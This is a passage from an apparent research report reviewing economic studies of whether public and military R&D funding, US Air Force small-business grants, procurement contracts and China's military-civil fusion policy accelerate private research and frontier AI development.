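This does not settle the question about defense research, because Antolin-Diaz and Surico do not separate it from nondefense research. The increases they isolate coincide with the Manhattan Project and Reagan's "Star Wars" program, but also with the civilian Moon program. Private investment and innovation fell in the early years after these increases, a result that deserves more attention than it usually gets. It counts against expecting a mobilization to speed up AI within two or three years.

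Dyèvre's *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (2024) studies individual American firms from 1950 to 2020. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, explains that Dyèvre used patents to identify which government research was relevant to each firm. A solar company, for example, would be close to the Energy Department in years when the department was patenting solar technology. Dyèvre found that a 1 percent decline in the public research a firm can draw on lowers its productivity growth by 0.03 to 0.08 percent. A January 2024 draft put the effect at 0.17 percent, and the June draft cut that by at least half.

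Dyèvre's study is good evidence that public research helps private firms, but it is not evidence about defense. According to *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025), Dyèvre left out the industries that include defense contractors and aerospace engineering so military buildups would not distort the results.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it compares | Main outcome | Time after the funding change |
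|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | Industries in 26 countries, and French firms | Private research spending | One year |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | The US economy over time | Productivity | Up to 15 years |
| Antolin-Diaz and Surico | The US economy over time | Output and productivity | Up to 15 years |
| Dyèvre | US firms with different patents | Firm productivity | About five years |

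Much of the disagreement disappears when only the earlier effects are compared. Moretti and colleagues find more private research a year after government funding rises and a small productivity gain soon after the money is spent. Fieldhouse and Mertens find more private research about five years after a defense increase and higher productivity between two and eight years after it. The disappointing results come later than Moretti and colleagues can measure.

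Comparisons of industries can also produce different results from national data. If an aerospace contract attracts engineers from chemical companies, a comparison of industries could show a gain where national figures show no change, the same error as counting relocated patents as new ones. But industry comparisons also miss benefits that spread from one industry to another, as Moretti and colleagues acknowledge, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

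Another problem is that defense and civilian research budgets often rise together. Clancy suggests that the effect Moretti and colleagues measured may come partly from civilian research. American data give this some support. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that each dollar of defense research capital was followed by as much as 93 cents of additional nondefense research capital. If Clancy is right, the productivity gain from defense research alone would be smaller still.

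Fieldhouse and Mertens also leave out the Second World War, for lack of detailed data. Antolin-Diaz and Surico include it but get similar results without it, so the war cannot fully explain the difference between the two papers' findings. But Fieldhouse and Mertens think it entirely plausible that wartime defense research contributed to the fast growth of the 1950s. If it did, their postwar sample leaves out defense research that raised growth.

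### Applying the elasticity to AI

The figure of 0.5 to 0.6 from Moretti and colleagues may not apply to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a government funds $1 billion of AI research a year at companies that spend $200 billion of their own, and then doubles its budget to $2 billion.

With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling public funding multiplies private research by 2 to the power of 0.5, or 1.41. With an elasticity of 0.6, the multiplier is 1.52. Doubling government funding from $1 billion to $2 billion should therefore raise private AI research by 41 to 52 percent, or $83 billion to $103 billion. If the government had started with $10 million, adding another $10 million would have had the same effect.

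This is obviously wrong, because no company would add tens of billions of dollars to its research budget in response to a grant worth half a percent of what it already spends. The elasticity is an average from industries where the government spent about $1 on research for every $12 of private money, and it describes modest changes around that level. The data don't show that it still holds at $1 for every $200, and the smaller the initial public budget, the less plausible the result becomes.

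The reasons for crowding in do not fit this case either. A billion dollars is too little to determine whether a $200 billion industry can afford its laboratories, and the leading companies can raise sums that few governments would match. Companies might learn something useful from a small public program, but they would have to learn a great deal to justify spending another $83 billion. The case for crowding in is stronger for small firms, or for a country whose AI companies have good ideas but cannot find investors.

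A more sensible method is to work in dollars. If each public dollar draws in 64 to 85 cents of private research spending, as in American aerospace and among French firms, the extra billion produces $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion of total research. That is less than 1 percent of what the industry already spends. If all of it became effective compute, and effective compute was otherwise growing threefold a year, the speed-up would be about three days. Even if the absurd prediction were correct, it would bring a given capability forward by only about four months.

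A real mobilization would be far larger than $1 billion, and the dollar figures would not hold at that scale. A program that tried to add $100 billion in a year would face the problem Goolsbee describes, in which much of the extra spending raises researchers' pay rather than the amount of research, long before it had spent all the money.

A given percentage increase in defense research also raises private research by less than the 0.5 elasticity implies, because defense is only part of what a government spends on research. Moretti and colleagues estimate that if France raised its defense research to the American share of GDP, a little more than doubling it, private French research would rise by 10.3 percent. Applying the 0.5 elasticity directly to the defense budget would predict a rise of over 40 percent.

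### Eight to fifteen years

Based on the average timing that Fieldhouse and Mertens found, a nondefense research budget that Congress passed in late 2026 would raise business productivity between about 2034 and 2041. Most forecasts of an AI race concern the next few years. If the decisive period comes before 2030, this gain, the best-documented benefit of public research, will come after it.

The full lag should not be applied to AI, though. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, research spending hardly changes for the first six quarters after Congress approves more money, and it peaks after about six years. The number of new science and engineering doctorates rises after seven or eight years, roughly the time it takes to win a grant, recruit a student and see the student graduate. Valuable patents increase from about the seventh year. Productivity rises last, because firms across the economy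 first have to adopt what the researchers found.

A frontier laboratory can use a better training method in its next model, perhaps within weeks, without waiting for the rest of the economy. It also does not need to wait for new doctorates if it can hire existing researchers, although this takes them from somewhere else. The delay at the start still applies, because eighteen months of almost unchanged spending would span several model generations. Defense money moves somewhat faster, and an emergency program could move faster still, but the ordinary budget process is too slow to matter much in a short race.

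If the lag has stayed the same, the public research that is raising productivity today received its funding between about 2011 and 2018, before most governments had an AI strategy. A country therefore cannot quickly enlarge any advantage it now gets from that research. Fieldhouse and Mertens caution that their estimates are averages for the whole postwar period and may well differ in the future. AI tools that speed up research could shorten the lag considerably, and data that end in 2021 would not show it.

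## What happens to firms that win military and security contracts

Public money should be most likely to prompt private research at small firms that struggle to find investors. Economists have tested this on the US Air Force's research grants to small businesses, using a ranking of applicants to compare winners with nearly identical losers. Others have studied large American contractors and Chinese firms that sell facial recognition to the police. Many of the winners did more research or released more products afterwards, but one kind of Air Force grant mainly helped firms win more grants. The contracts in the main studies also all date from 2019 or earlier, before the race to build large language models.

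### Two kinds of Air Force competition

The Small Business Innovation Research program has paid small American firms to do research for federal agencies since 1982. It spent $3.11 billion in 2018, including $1.32 billion from the Defense Department. A firm first competes for a small Phase 1 award to fund a proof of concept. It can then apply for a Phase 2 award of $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype.

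For most of the program's history, the Air Force told applicants what to make. In one notice, it asked for an affordable, durable, conductive coating that could replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added a second competition, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of competition Conventional and the second Open, and measures how winning each affected firms. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research. The researchers had the names and scores of losing applicants, which the Air Force never publishes.

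In both competitions, three officials independently score each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial potential. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds proposals from the highest total down until the money runs out. Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to compare firms on either side of the resulting cutoff, giving more weight to those closest to it.

An official would have found it hard to get a favored applicant chosen. About 81 percent of applicants had at least one score that conflicted with the final decision, such as a winner whose team scored lower than some loser's. Howell and colleagues' main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won a grant from the program, and they followed these firms until January 2023.

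### What winning changed

The table gives the change in a firm's chance of each outcome, in percentage points, when it won an award.

| Later outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the grant program | +11.4 | −8.6, not distinguishable from zero |
| Venture capital investment | about +12 | No effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 | Negative, weak evidence |
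| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | +7 | No effect |
| Another grant from the same program | No effect | Large increase, weak evidence |

An Open Phase 1 award was worth about $50,000 and a Conventional one $150,000. Based on these estimates, 100 Open awards, costing $5 million, would lead to about 11 more firms winning a defense contract, 12 more raising venture investment and 9 more obtaining a patent. A hundred Conventional awards, costing $15 million, would produce none of these gains.

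The margins of error are wide, and Howell and colleagues urge some caution about the size of the contract effect. They also describe the 12-point venture figure in two ways, once as the effect of an Open award and once as the gap between the effects of Open and Conventional awards. But the gap between the two programs held up when they added controls, looked only at firms within two places of the award cutoff, or measured outcomes in dollars.

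The $50,000 itself is probably not the main reason for such a large effect. An Open winner had three months to show that someone in the Air Force might want its product, and it could then tell investors that a very large customer was interested. Investors may also have been counting on a Phase 2 award, which averaged about $830,000.

The best-known Open winner is Anduril, a maker of military software and drones founded in 2017. Its first US government contract was an Open award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one of two companies to build a new drone combat aircraft. But Anduril had venture capital and might well have succeeded without the award. Comparing firms ranked just above and just below the award cutoff gives much better evidence than any single success.

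Repeat winners have long been a worry in the program. Critics call them "SBIR mills", after the program's initials, because they live on grants and sell little to the military or anyone else. Conventional awards seem to lead to further grants, an effect that is only weakly significant in the main sample but also appears in the data from 2003 to 2016, before Open existed. Howell and colleagues found no such effect from Open awards, and nearly all of the Open applicants in 2020 were new to the program. However, the Open competition was only two years old and had had little time to produce repeat winners.

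### Whether better applicants explain the result

Open applicants were more likely than Conventional applicants to be in the San Francisco Bay Area, Boston or New York, and to have venture capital already (9.7 percent compared with 2.3 percent). Stronger applicants alone could not produce an effect, because winners are compared only with losers of the same competition. But firms of this type might gain more from any award, in which case the Air Force could have achieved a similar result by keeping its detailed requests and advertising them better to such firms.

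Howell and colleagues found that controlling for a firm's age, size and technology barely changed the results. They also used software to measure how varied the proposals for each Conventional topic were, reasoning that a loosely worded request draws a wider range of ideas. Winners of loosely worded topics later produced more and better patents than winners of narrow ones, and winning a narrow one seems to have reduced patenting.

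The most convincing check uses 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before applying to an Open one. For these firms, an Open award raised the chance of a later defense contract by 15.1 percentage points and of an unusually original patent by 10.7 points. The effect on venture capital was no longer significant after adding controls. Freedom to propose an idea therefore seems to matter for contracts and patents regardless of who applies, while the effect on investment may depend on attracting the kind of startup that investors like.

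The applicants were very small firms, with about 20 employees on average, and half had five or fewer. Air Force interest can greatly improve the prospects of such a firm, but it would do little for a company that already raises billions of dollars from investors. Grants like these could still affect frontier AI if a tiny firm invented a training method that the large laboratories then adopted. The study does not show how often that happens, because it measures contracts, investment and patents across all the technologies the Air Force buys.

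### The promise of later orders

Large firms respond to a different incentive. A US government research contract often carries an unwritten promise that the firm with the best technology will get the production order without having to compete for it. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025) argue in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* that this "guaranteed demand" leads companies to spend their own money on the government's research problems.

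In one model, two firms compete to build the better prototype for a prize. The government can see which prototype is better but not how hard each firm worked. If the firms spend *x* and *y* on research, the first wins with probability *x* / (*x* + *y*). Each firm then does best by spending a quarter of the prize, or $25 million if the prize is $100 million.

Once a firm has won the research contest, someone has to manufacture the product. The government could pay the firm its prize and hold a separate auction among manufacturers, in which the one with the lowest cost wins and receives a payment equal to the second-lowest cost. Alternatively, it could offer the research winner a single payment for the finished product. If the research firm cannot manufacture, both arrangements cost the government the same, because the firm would run the same auction itself.

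A research firm that can also manufacture adds a bidder for the production contract, which tends to lower the second-lowest cost. If that cost falls from $500 million to $480 million, the government can pay $20 million less in total for the same quality without weakening the firm's incentive to do the research. The firm covers part of its research cost from its expected production earnings, and in the accounts this private spending looks like crowding in.

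In April 2021 NASA gave SpaceX alone a $2.9 billion contract to build a lunar lander, although it had been expected to choose two companies. Blue Origin, a losing bidder, protested unsuccessfully and offered to put up to $2 billion of its own money into the project to stay in the competition. In 2023 Blue Origin won a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander.

*The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025), a dissertation that includes a version of the same study, matches $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to 4,520 publicly traded companies between 1980 and 2015. An extra $10 million in research contracts led companies to spend $5.3 million more of their own money on research. They also published 3 percent more scientific papers and employed 12 percent more renowned scientists, but they did not produce more patents.

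The 53 cents of private money for each public dollar is slightly below the 64 cents that the industry-level elasticity implies for American aerospace. Like Moretti and colleagues, Belenzon and Cioaca used an instrumental variable, predicting each company's contracts from changes in purchasing across whole industries. They also studied the shifts in defense spending caused by the end of the Cold War.

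Contracts don't state the promise. Belenzon and Cioaca infer it because the effect appears in early-stage research at large firms that can also manufacture. Investors seem to believe in it too. In *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) used share prices to estimate that a research contract is worth on average 19 times what the contract itself could pay. A few contracts account for much of that average, and only 7.5 percent of firms ever received one in the top quarter by value.

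The effect has weakened. Starting in the 1990s, the government bought more commercial products and awarded fewer production contracts without competition, which made winning the research stage less valuable. This was partly intentional, because guaranteed orders also favor big incumbents over small firms.

Like the firms in the model, frontier AI companies are large, do research that outsiders find hard to judge, and run the finished product themselves. But the Pentagon is the only American customer for a stealth bomber, while a company with a leading AI model can sell it to millions of people and businesses. The reward for having the best model is already mostly commercial, so promised government orders add little unless they are enormous. The Pentagon also made awards with the same ceiling to four AI companies in 2025, so none was rewarded for being ahead of the others. Even if the companies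 spent the full $800 million on research and it drew in private money at Cioaca's rate, they would add about $424 million of their own.

Cioaca also studied $42 billion of research contracts awarded to high-technology startups and found that slow-growing startups benefited more than fast-growing ones. Leading AI laboratories are very unlike slow-growing startups, so they may benefit less from such contracts.

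### Police data and Chinese facial recognition firms

Government contracts can also give firms data they cannot buy. Chinese police forces hold huge amounts of video of people's faces, and facial recognition firms need such video to train their software. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether firms that got access to this video through police contracts also made more products for commercial customers.

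Their model starts from the fact that a firm can use the same data twice. Commercial software and government software both depend on four inputs:

- data from the government,
- data the firm collects privately,
- shared tools, such as software for managing large datasets,
- staff and equipment, which can work on only one kind of product at a time.

More police data improves a firm's commercial products directly. It also gives the firm a reason to build better shared tools, which improve those products further. But the firm may collect less data of its own and move engineers from commercial work to police work. Suppose the extra data leads to three more commercial products and the better tools lead to one more, but moving engineers leads to two fewer. The firm gains two products overall. If it moved more engineers, the total could be zero or negative, so only evidence can settle whether serving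 the police helps or hurts a firm's other business.

Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software and searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. A 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang Province, for example, required a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images. The researchers counted each firm's products using the register where Chinese companies must record new software, and trained a neural network to sort the products by intended customer.

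Public records don't show how much data firms received under these contracts, so the study uses surveillance cameras per person as a proxy. For each prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and its surroundings, it divides the number of high-resolution cameras that local agencies had bought before the contract by the population. A contract counts as data-rich if its prefecture is above the median and data-scarce if it is below.

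The study then used a form of difference-in-differences to compare how firms' output changed after a first contract of each kind. Because the comparison includes only firms that won police contracts, it removes the effects of advantages that any such contract brings, like money, reputation and political contacts.

Three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, a gain of 20.2 percent over their pre-contract output. They had also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so the commercial gain did not displace their work for the police.

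Beraja and colleagues tested this result in several ways. Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than the comparison firms, but the two groups' output followed parallel trends before the contract. The estimate held when they controlled for the value of the contract and the wealth of the area, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai or contracts from a firm's home province. The neural network is a weak point because its typical accuracy in identifying a product's customer was only 72 percent, and any government product it mislabeled as commercial would inflate the estimated commercial gain. But stricter thresholds for calling a product commercial did not change the result.

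Most of the growth in commercial products did not depend on having more data than other police suppliers. After three years, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than their earlier record and general trends would predict. Firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more on top of that, roughly a quarter of their total increase. The 5.8 is harder to interpret, because the police may have chosen firms that were about to grow, and even a data-scarce contract provides some data. Still, it suggests that the ordinary benefits of having a big customer may have mattered more than exceptional access to video.

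### Unrest and procurement

Political demand also drives these purchases. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese police forces buy more facial recognition in the three months after local protests and other unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest is associated with a 0.2-standard-deviation increase in purchases.

Police might buy more software in places with more unrest for other reasons, so the researchers also used the weather to predict unrest. Thunder and rain affect whether people gather in the street, but give police no other obvious reason to buy software. This method nearly doubles the estimate, to about 0.38. However, it relies on a random division of the data, and the median estimate across 100 such divisions was 0.24, close to the simple estimate.

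The software seems to work for its buyers. Weather that usually brings unrest had about a quarter less effect on unrest in places where the police had bought one standard deviation more of the software. Purchases by other local agencies made no such difference.

Two years after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had released about 10 more products than it otherwise would have, a 48.6 percent increase, and around half of them were commercial. The increase of 10 is much larger than the 1.9 because it reflects everything that comes with a contract, including the extra data. Winners were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without contracts were harmed, even those in the same cities, so the winners probably did not gain just by taking business from rivals.

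Some of the estimates are fragile. Firms with police contracts released 9.8 more products than firms with contracts from other agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. With controls for the firm's size and the contract's value, the gap shrinks to 4.0 and is no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues think controlling for the contract's value goes too far, because money is one of the ways a contract helps, but without that control the estimate partly reflects the effect of the money.

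"AI-tocracy" presents its findings as a loop in which unrest leads the state to buy AI, the purchases help firms improve it, and better AI makes unrest less likely. The paper also says that China's progress in AI is not mainly rooted in repression.

### From faces to language models

The Chinese results are the strongest evidence here that state action can help a country lead in AI. Chinese firms were among the world's best at facial recognition, which was a real AI industry, and police data probably contributed to that. But this is a rare case in which a state had a large supply of the input that firms were short of.

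Language models mainly need text and computer code, much of which is public, and graded practice tasks. Police video of pedestrians is no use for most of this. The products in the Chinese studies were also modest. Beraja and colleagues use "frontier innovation" for any new product in a frontier technology, and acknowledge that most of these were small inventions that did not move the frontier much. So a 20 percent increase in retail software is a poor guide to how soon anyone will train a better general-purpose model.

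The data end in 2019, so they don't show whether governments have since supplied data for language models. State records could in principle be useful because developers could turn them into graded practice tasks that no competitor could copy. For example, a tax agency has millions of returns with the auditor's verdict attached, and a health service has scans with the eventual diagnosis. Such tasks would help most in fields where the answer depends on what happened to real people. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so a laboratory can produce its own tasks without government data.

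A study modeled on the Chinese one would compare developers that got such records with similar developers that did not, and test whether the first group's models improved faster on the related skills. It would also need to test general ability, because a model that gets better only at reading tax returns has not advanced the frontier. Military contracts could also give developers useful data, since a firm that adapts a model for an army may see the army's data. The Chinese award notices that CSET collected can show who won and for how much, but they contain little information about what data the winner could keep or reuse.

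If officials give records to a few chosen firms, this might also work against a state's wider aims, because other firms may fall behind or never enter the market. Beraja and colleagues mention this risk. It would matter less in a national project that had already merged the leading developers.

### Who chooses the technical direction

Air Force grants failed when officials specified the product, yet Chinese police forces also specified what they wanted and their suppliers did well. This is probably because the police asked for facial recognition, which the firms were already making and could also sell to others. A shop that wants to track its customers needs much the same software as a police force. By contrast, a firm that spends nine months on a replacement for silver paint may end up with a product that only the Air Force would buy.

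Other evidence in Howell and colleagues fits this. Loosely worded Conventional topics did better than narrow ones. Earlier research by Howell found strong benefits from Energy Department grants under the same small-business program, and that department's topics are broad, such as solar hardware and software or underground energy. The effect of Open awards on later defense contracts was also larger among firms outside the aerospace and defense industry, whose products are more likely to have civilian buyers.

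Many of the Chinese army's AI requests have detailed specifications and short deadlines, which makes them look more like the Conventional kind. The army may get useful tools this way, but the firms are unlikely to learn much that improves their general models.

A national program for frontier AI would not have to repeat the mistake, because "build the most capable general model" is a broad goal that the companies already share. The danger would come if officials also made the narrower choices, such as which training methods to scale up and which experiments get the chips. Company researchers know far more about these, and an official who insisted on military applications early on could pull the best people away from improving general capabilities.

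The Air Force also funded many ideas in each Open competition, so most could fail without much harm. A project that put most of a country's chips behind one training run would have to choose a few ideas and drop the rest, even if engineers made every choice. The grant results therefore support having the government supply money and customers while firms choose their own methods, which is closer to current American practice than to a single national project.

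## Firms and regions under China's military-civil fusion policy

The Air Force grants and the Chinese police contracts were separate programs with their own rules. Other researchers have tried to measure China's fusion policy as a whole by treating it as a natural experiment, an event that reaches some firms or places and not others for reasons outside their control. They find fairly consistently that companies spent more on research once the policy reached them. Whether the companies also invented more is much less clear, and the clearest technology gains are in defense.

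### Listed companies after 2015

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *China's distinctive civil–military integration policy and firm innovation*, matched firms affected by the 2015 national strategy with similar firms. They then compared how the two groups changed from before the strategy to after it, a form of difference-in-differences.

Research intensity, usually measured as the share of revenue that a firm spends on research, rose notably. Neither innovation output nor innovation efficiency, roughly the output a firm gets for its research effort, changed significantly. If spending rose and output stayed flat, efficiency should have fallen. Since no significant fall appeared, the data may be too noisy to detect a modest gain in output. Alternatively, some firms may have relabeled ordinary costs as research once the state began to reward it.

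The effect appeared mainly in large firms and firms that already did military work. In the Air Force's Open competition, by contrast, firms from outside the defense industry gained more. Wang and colleagues also found that the strategy led firms to form new partnerships but did not deepen existing ones. They conclude that it had not yet deeply affected how firms innovate.

Using data from 2007 to 2017, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinese Defense Industry Reforms and Military Firm Performance* that the market value of listed military firms was on average 6.7 percent higher after March 2015. The increase was larger for firms that were poor at innovation or badly governed. They take this as a sign that the policy improved the firms' research, but market value doesn't measure technology, and investors might equally have expected more orders or expected outside capital to reform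 badly run companies. Chinese share prices also soared and crashed in the middle of 2015, and defense shares may have kept some of their gains.

### Private firms that qualify for weapons work

A private Chinese company needs government certificates before it can work on weapons. The four kinds cover secrecy, quality control, manufacturing, and research and production. *Can Private Enterprises Improve Their Technological Innovation by Joining the Military Business?* (Yang and Liu, 2022) compares 107 listed private companies that had obtained certificates with 1,328 that had none, from 2001 to 2018. It counts a company as part of the military business for five years after its last certificate, because certificates expire after that time.

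Certified companies spent about 2 percentage points more of their revenue on research, in a sample where the average was 5 percent. They also applied for about 27 percent more invention patents, or a little over one extra application a year for an average company. Invention patents cover new technical solutions and undergo strict examination. Applications for utility model and design patents, which cover a product's structure and appearance and require much less technical novelty, did not rise. The increase in all patents combined was not statistically significant.

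| Private firms | Extra research spending (percentage points of revenue) | Extra invention patents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 27% |
| Small and medium-sized | 3.9 | 16%, not significant |
| Large | 0.6, not significant | 38% |
| Less market-oriented regions | 3.5 | 28% |
| More market-oriented regions | 1.2 | 23% |

The table doesn't fit well with the idea that military work leads companies to do more research, which then produces inventions. Small firms spent more on research but didn't clearly invent more, while large firms invented more without a clear rise in spending. The regional result also runs against the usual view that competition makes firms innovative, though the paper's abstract reports that result backwards. Yang and Liu suggest that firms in less market-oriented regions get government money more easily and start from a lower technical level, where progress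 is easier. If so, this is another case of state support working best for firms that are behind.

Deeper involvement didn't help much either. Companies that held all four certificates raised their research spending by 2.5 points, but their invention patents rose by only 4 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the full sample, each additional point of research intensity went with about 7 percent more invention patents at companies without certificates and about 1 percent more at certified ones. The gap was narrower when Yang and Liu used research spending from two years earlier, so part of it may be delay, since weapons projects are long and complicated and newcomers need time to learn. Companies may also keep military inventions secret instead of patenting them, in which case patents would understate what they achieved.

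Yang and Liu's main estimate probably overstates the effect of certification. It controls for differences between industries and between years but not for permanent differences between companies. A company must already have good technology to qualify, so certified companies may have spent more on research all along. Two checks make the result more believable. Certified companies did not pull ahead in the eight years before they qualified, and among certified companies alone, research spending was higher after certification than before it. But with 107 companies, some certified for only a few years, these estimates are all imprecise.

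### Demonstration bases

Starting around 2010, China's industry ministry also named 36 fusion demonstration bases in 30 cities. These bases are clusters of firms that local governments support with tax breaks, investment funds and help with loans. In 2018, for example, Xi'an set aside 200 million yuan a year (about $30 million) for fusion firms.

Researchers compared these 30 cities with 255 others from 2006 to 2017. The cities with bases "upgraded" their industrial structure more, but the average gain was only weakly significant. It came from less developed regions and provincial capitals, with no clear effect in developed regions or ordinary cities. The distribution of workers among a city's industries did not improve anywhere, except perhaps in provincial capitals.

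Upgrading here is measured as service output divided by industrial output. A city could therefore raise its score by opening restaurants or closing a steel mill, and a base that built factories could lower its city's score.

The ministry did not choose the cities at random, so the researchers used whether a city had a garrison or a strong military industry as an instrumental variable. Such cities were much more likely to get a base. But garrisons probably also affect services in other ways, which would make the instrument invalid. From 2007 the army hired civilian companies for catering, medical care, transport and other support work, and in 2015 it began to cut 300,000 troops, many of them cooks and drivers whose work went to civilians. Services would have grown in garrison towns even without the bases.

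Yang and Zhang (2025), in *China's Civil-Military Integration and Regional Defence Innovation*, used data on 31 provinces from 2005 to 2020 and found that national fusion zones raised both the quantity and the quality of a province's defense innovation. Neighboring provinces benefited too. The effect was stronger in western China, in provinces with more government support for defense, and in provinces with less developed technology markets.

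The finding is plausible, since the zones were meant to help the defense industry, but much of that industry was already in western China. The area around Chengdu, Deyang and Mianyang in Sichuan has about a fifth of the country's licensed weapons research and production units. Defense budgets rose throughout the period, and provinces with many weapons plants would have gained the most even without a zone. It is also odd that the effect was especially strong in provinces 400 to 800 kilometers from a zone, too far for engineers to meet often or change jobs without moving.

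### Private companies as suppliers

Case studies help explain why the gains went mainly to established military firms. *Modernizing a giant* (Dupont-Sinhsattanak, 2025) combines the accounts of listed Chinese companies with case studies of the defense industry. Fusion pushed state-owned firms to become more efficient and focus on their core business, and private firms gradually entered the industry. But state firms still receive larger subsidies than private ones and are better connected to the national research system. Private companies mostly supply parts to the big conglomerates, the only firms that can assemble advanced weapons.

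An earlier study, Lim's *Can "China Model" Compete?* (2021), was more negative. It used a dataset built from policy documents and described fusion as a new kind of industrial policy meant to make China's high-tech industry as a whole more competitive. Lim found that, despite a broad mobilization of political, administrative and economic resources, the policy had fallen far short of its original aim of getting defense and private firms to compete and cooperate, and that its effect on technology was still uncertain.

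A supplier of radar components does not choose the radar's design, and it learns less from the project than the firm that assembles the system. So even where fusion brought private companies into defense work, they may have learned little they could use elsewhere. AI could be an exception, because the companies with the best models are private and the army needs their models more than it needs components.

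### Other policies and uncertain dates

Any other change in 2015 that affected the same firms will show up as an effect of the fusion strategy. China announced Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade manufacturing, that same year, and it had set up a national fund for the chip industry the year before. Zhang and Zheng (2021), in *国家产业投资基金与企业创新* (National Industrial Investment Funds and Corporate Innovation), applied difference-in-differences to listed companies from 2009 to 2019 and credited the chip fund with raising research spending, mainly at large firms. Wang and colleagues credit fusion with raising research spending around the same time, also mainly at large firms. Both could be right, but a military electronics company may have been in both groups, in which case neither study can separate the two policies' effects on its spending.

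The 2015 starting date is also doubtful because the policy grew gradually, so no single date cleanly separates the periods before and after it. Beijing issued guidelines on bringing non-state firms into the defense industry in 2008 and on attracting private capital in 2012. Some companies were therefore already responding before 2015, which would make the measured effect too small.

Bases and certificates started at different times in different places, which creates a more technical problem for studies of them. Suppose city A gets a base in 2010 and its patent count starts rising by 5 a year, and the same happens in city B from 2014. The standard method uses A as one of the comparisons for B. Because A's count is still rising by 5 a year after 2014, B's base appears to have done nothing. The error is probably small for the study of 285 cities and for Yang and Liu, because most of their cities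 and companies never joined the program and make good comparisons. It could be serious for Yang and Zhang's study of 31 provinces. The 36 bases were spread over 22 provinces, so if the zones in that study are the same bases, only nine provinces never had one.

### What Chinese patents measure

Most of these studies measure technology by counting patents, and Chinese patent counts are a poor guide to invention. For years local governments paid companies and universities to apply for patents, and officials had patent targets to meet. Patents also help a company qualify as a "high-tech enterprise", which cuts its income tax rate from 25 to 15 percent. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to stop paying for applications and to phase out their other patent subsidies by 2025. Almost all the data in the fusion studies predate that order.

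Other policies also increase patents, often mostly the less demanding types. Wang, Wang and Kong (2024), in *国家产融合作试点城市建设能否促进企业创新？* (Can Pilot Cities for Industry-Finance Cooperation Promote Corporate Innovation?), studied a program that encouraged banks to lend to industry in selected cities. Companies there applied for significantly more patents, but mainly for utility models and designs. The program made loans easier to get rather than paying subsidies, so firms were not filing patents to collect a reward. Total patents can therefore rise with few new inventions, even without such a reward. The increase that Yang and Liu found is more encouraging than most because it was in invention patents.

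Some recent evidence is more favorable to Chinese patents. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to identify AI patents among those granted in the two countries. About 97 percent of the patents it labeled as AI were AI patents, and it found 91 percent of all the AI patents. China now gets more AI patents each year than the United States. A Stanford summary of the research, SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, reports that in both countries the stock market values AI patents more highly than other patents, including those held by Chinese state firms and universities.

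This premium is evidence that Chinese AI patents have some value. But it compares AI patents with other patents in the same country, so it does not show that a Chinese AI patent is worth as much as an American one. Chinese AI inventors also cite American frontier research far more than American inventors cite Chinese frontier research, as one would expect of a country building quickly on foreign ideas.

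### Policies aimed at AI

No study seems to measure the fusion policy's effect on AI companies or AI patents. Research on fusion and AI, including work by McFaul and colleagues, mostly covers how the army obtains civilian AI. The closest estimates come from studies of other government policies.

- Ding (2025), in *人工智能政策提升企业智能创新能力的机制研究* (How AI Policies Raise Firms' Capacity for AI Innovation), found that AI policies increased the AI innovation capacity of listed firms between 2010 and 2022, by easing their finances, raising research spending and attracting skilled staff. (This is Ding Ziyi of Nanjing University, not Jeffrey Ding.)
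- Li and Sun (2026), in *Future Industrial Policy and Artificial Intelligence Development*, compared Chinese cities from 2009 to 2023 and found that local policies for "future industries" sped up AI development. The effect was stronger in cities where AI was less developed.
- Wang and Hu (2025), in *Fostering AI Innovation*, found that AI policies raised firms' market value and their stock of data, but that patent quality improved only when firms reorganized their own business around AI.

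These results are more relevant than the fusion studies because the policies were aimed at AI. But they cover hundreds of ordinary companies and cities that are learning to use AI, few of which have trained a frontier model. The gains in less advanced cities look like catching up.

The samples in the main fusion studies end between 2017 and 2020, before the race to build large language models. Newer data would not solve this problem, because only a handful of Chinese companies train models near the frontier. A study comparing three or four of them before and after a fusion policy could not separate the policy's effect from everything else that happened to them.

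The existing numbers allow only a rough illustration. Yang and Liu's result implies that an average company would raise its research spending from 5 percent of revenue to about 7 percent, a 40 percent increase. If an AI developer's effective compute rose once by 40 percent and was otherwise growing threefold a year, a given capability would arrive a little under four months earlier. Even this overstates the gain, because the leading developers already spend far more than 7 percent of their revenue on research, and a company that is spending all it can raise has no reason to spend 40 percent more because it has a certificate to work on weapons.

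## Government investment funds and subsidies in China

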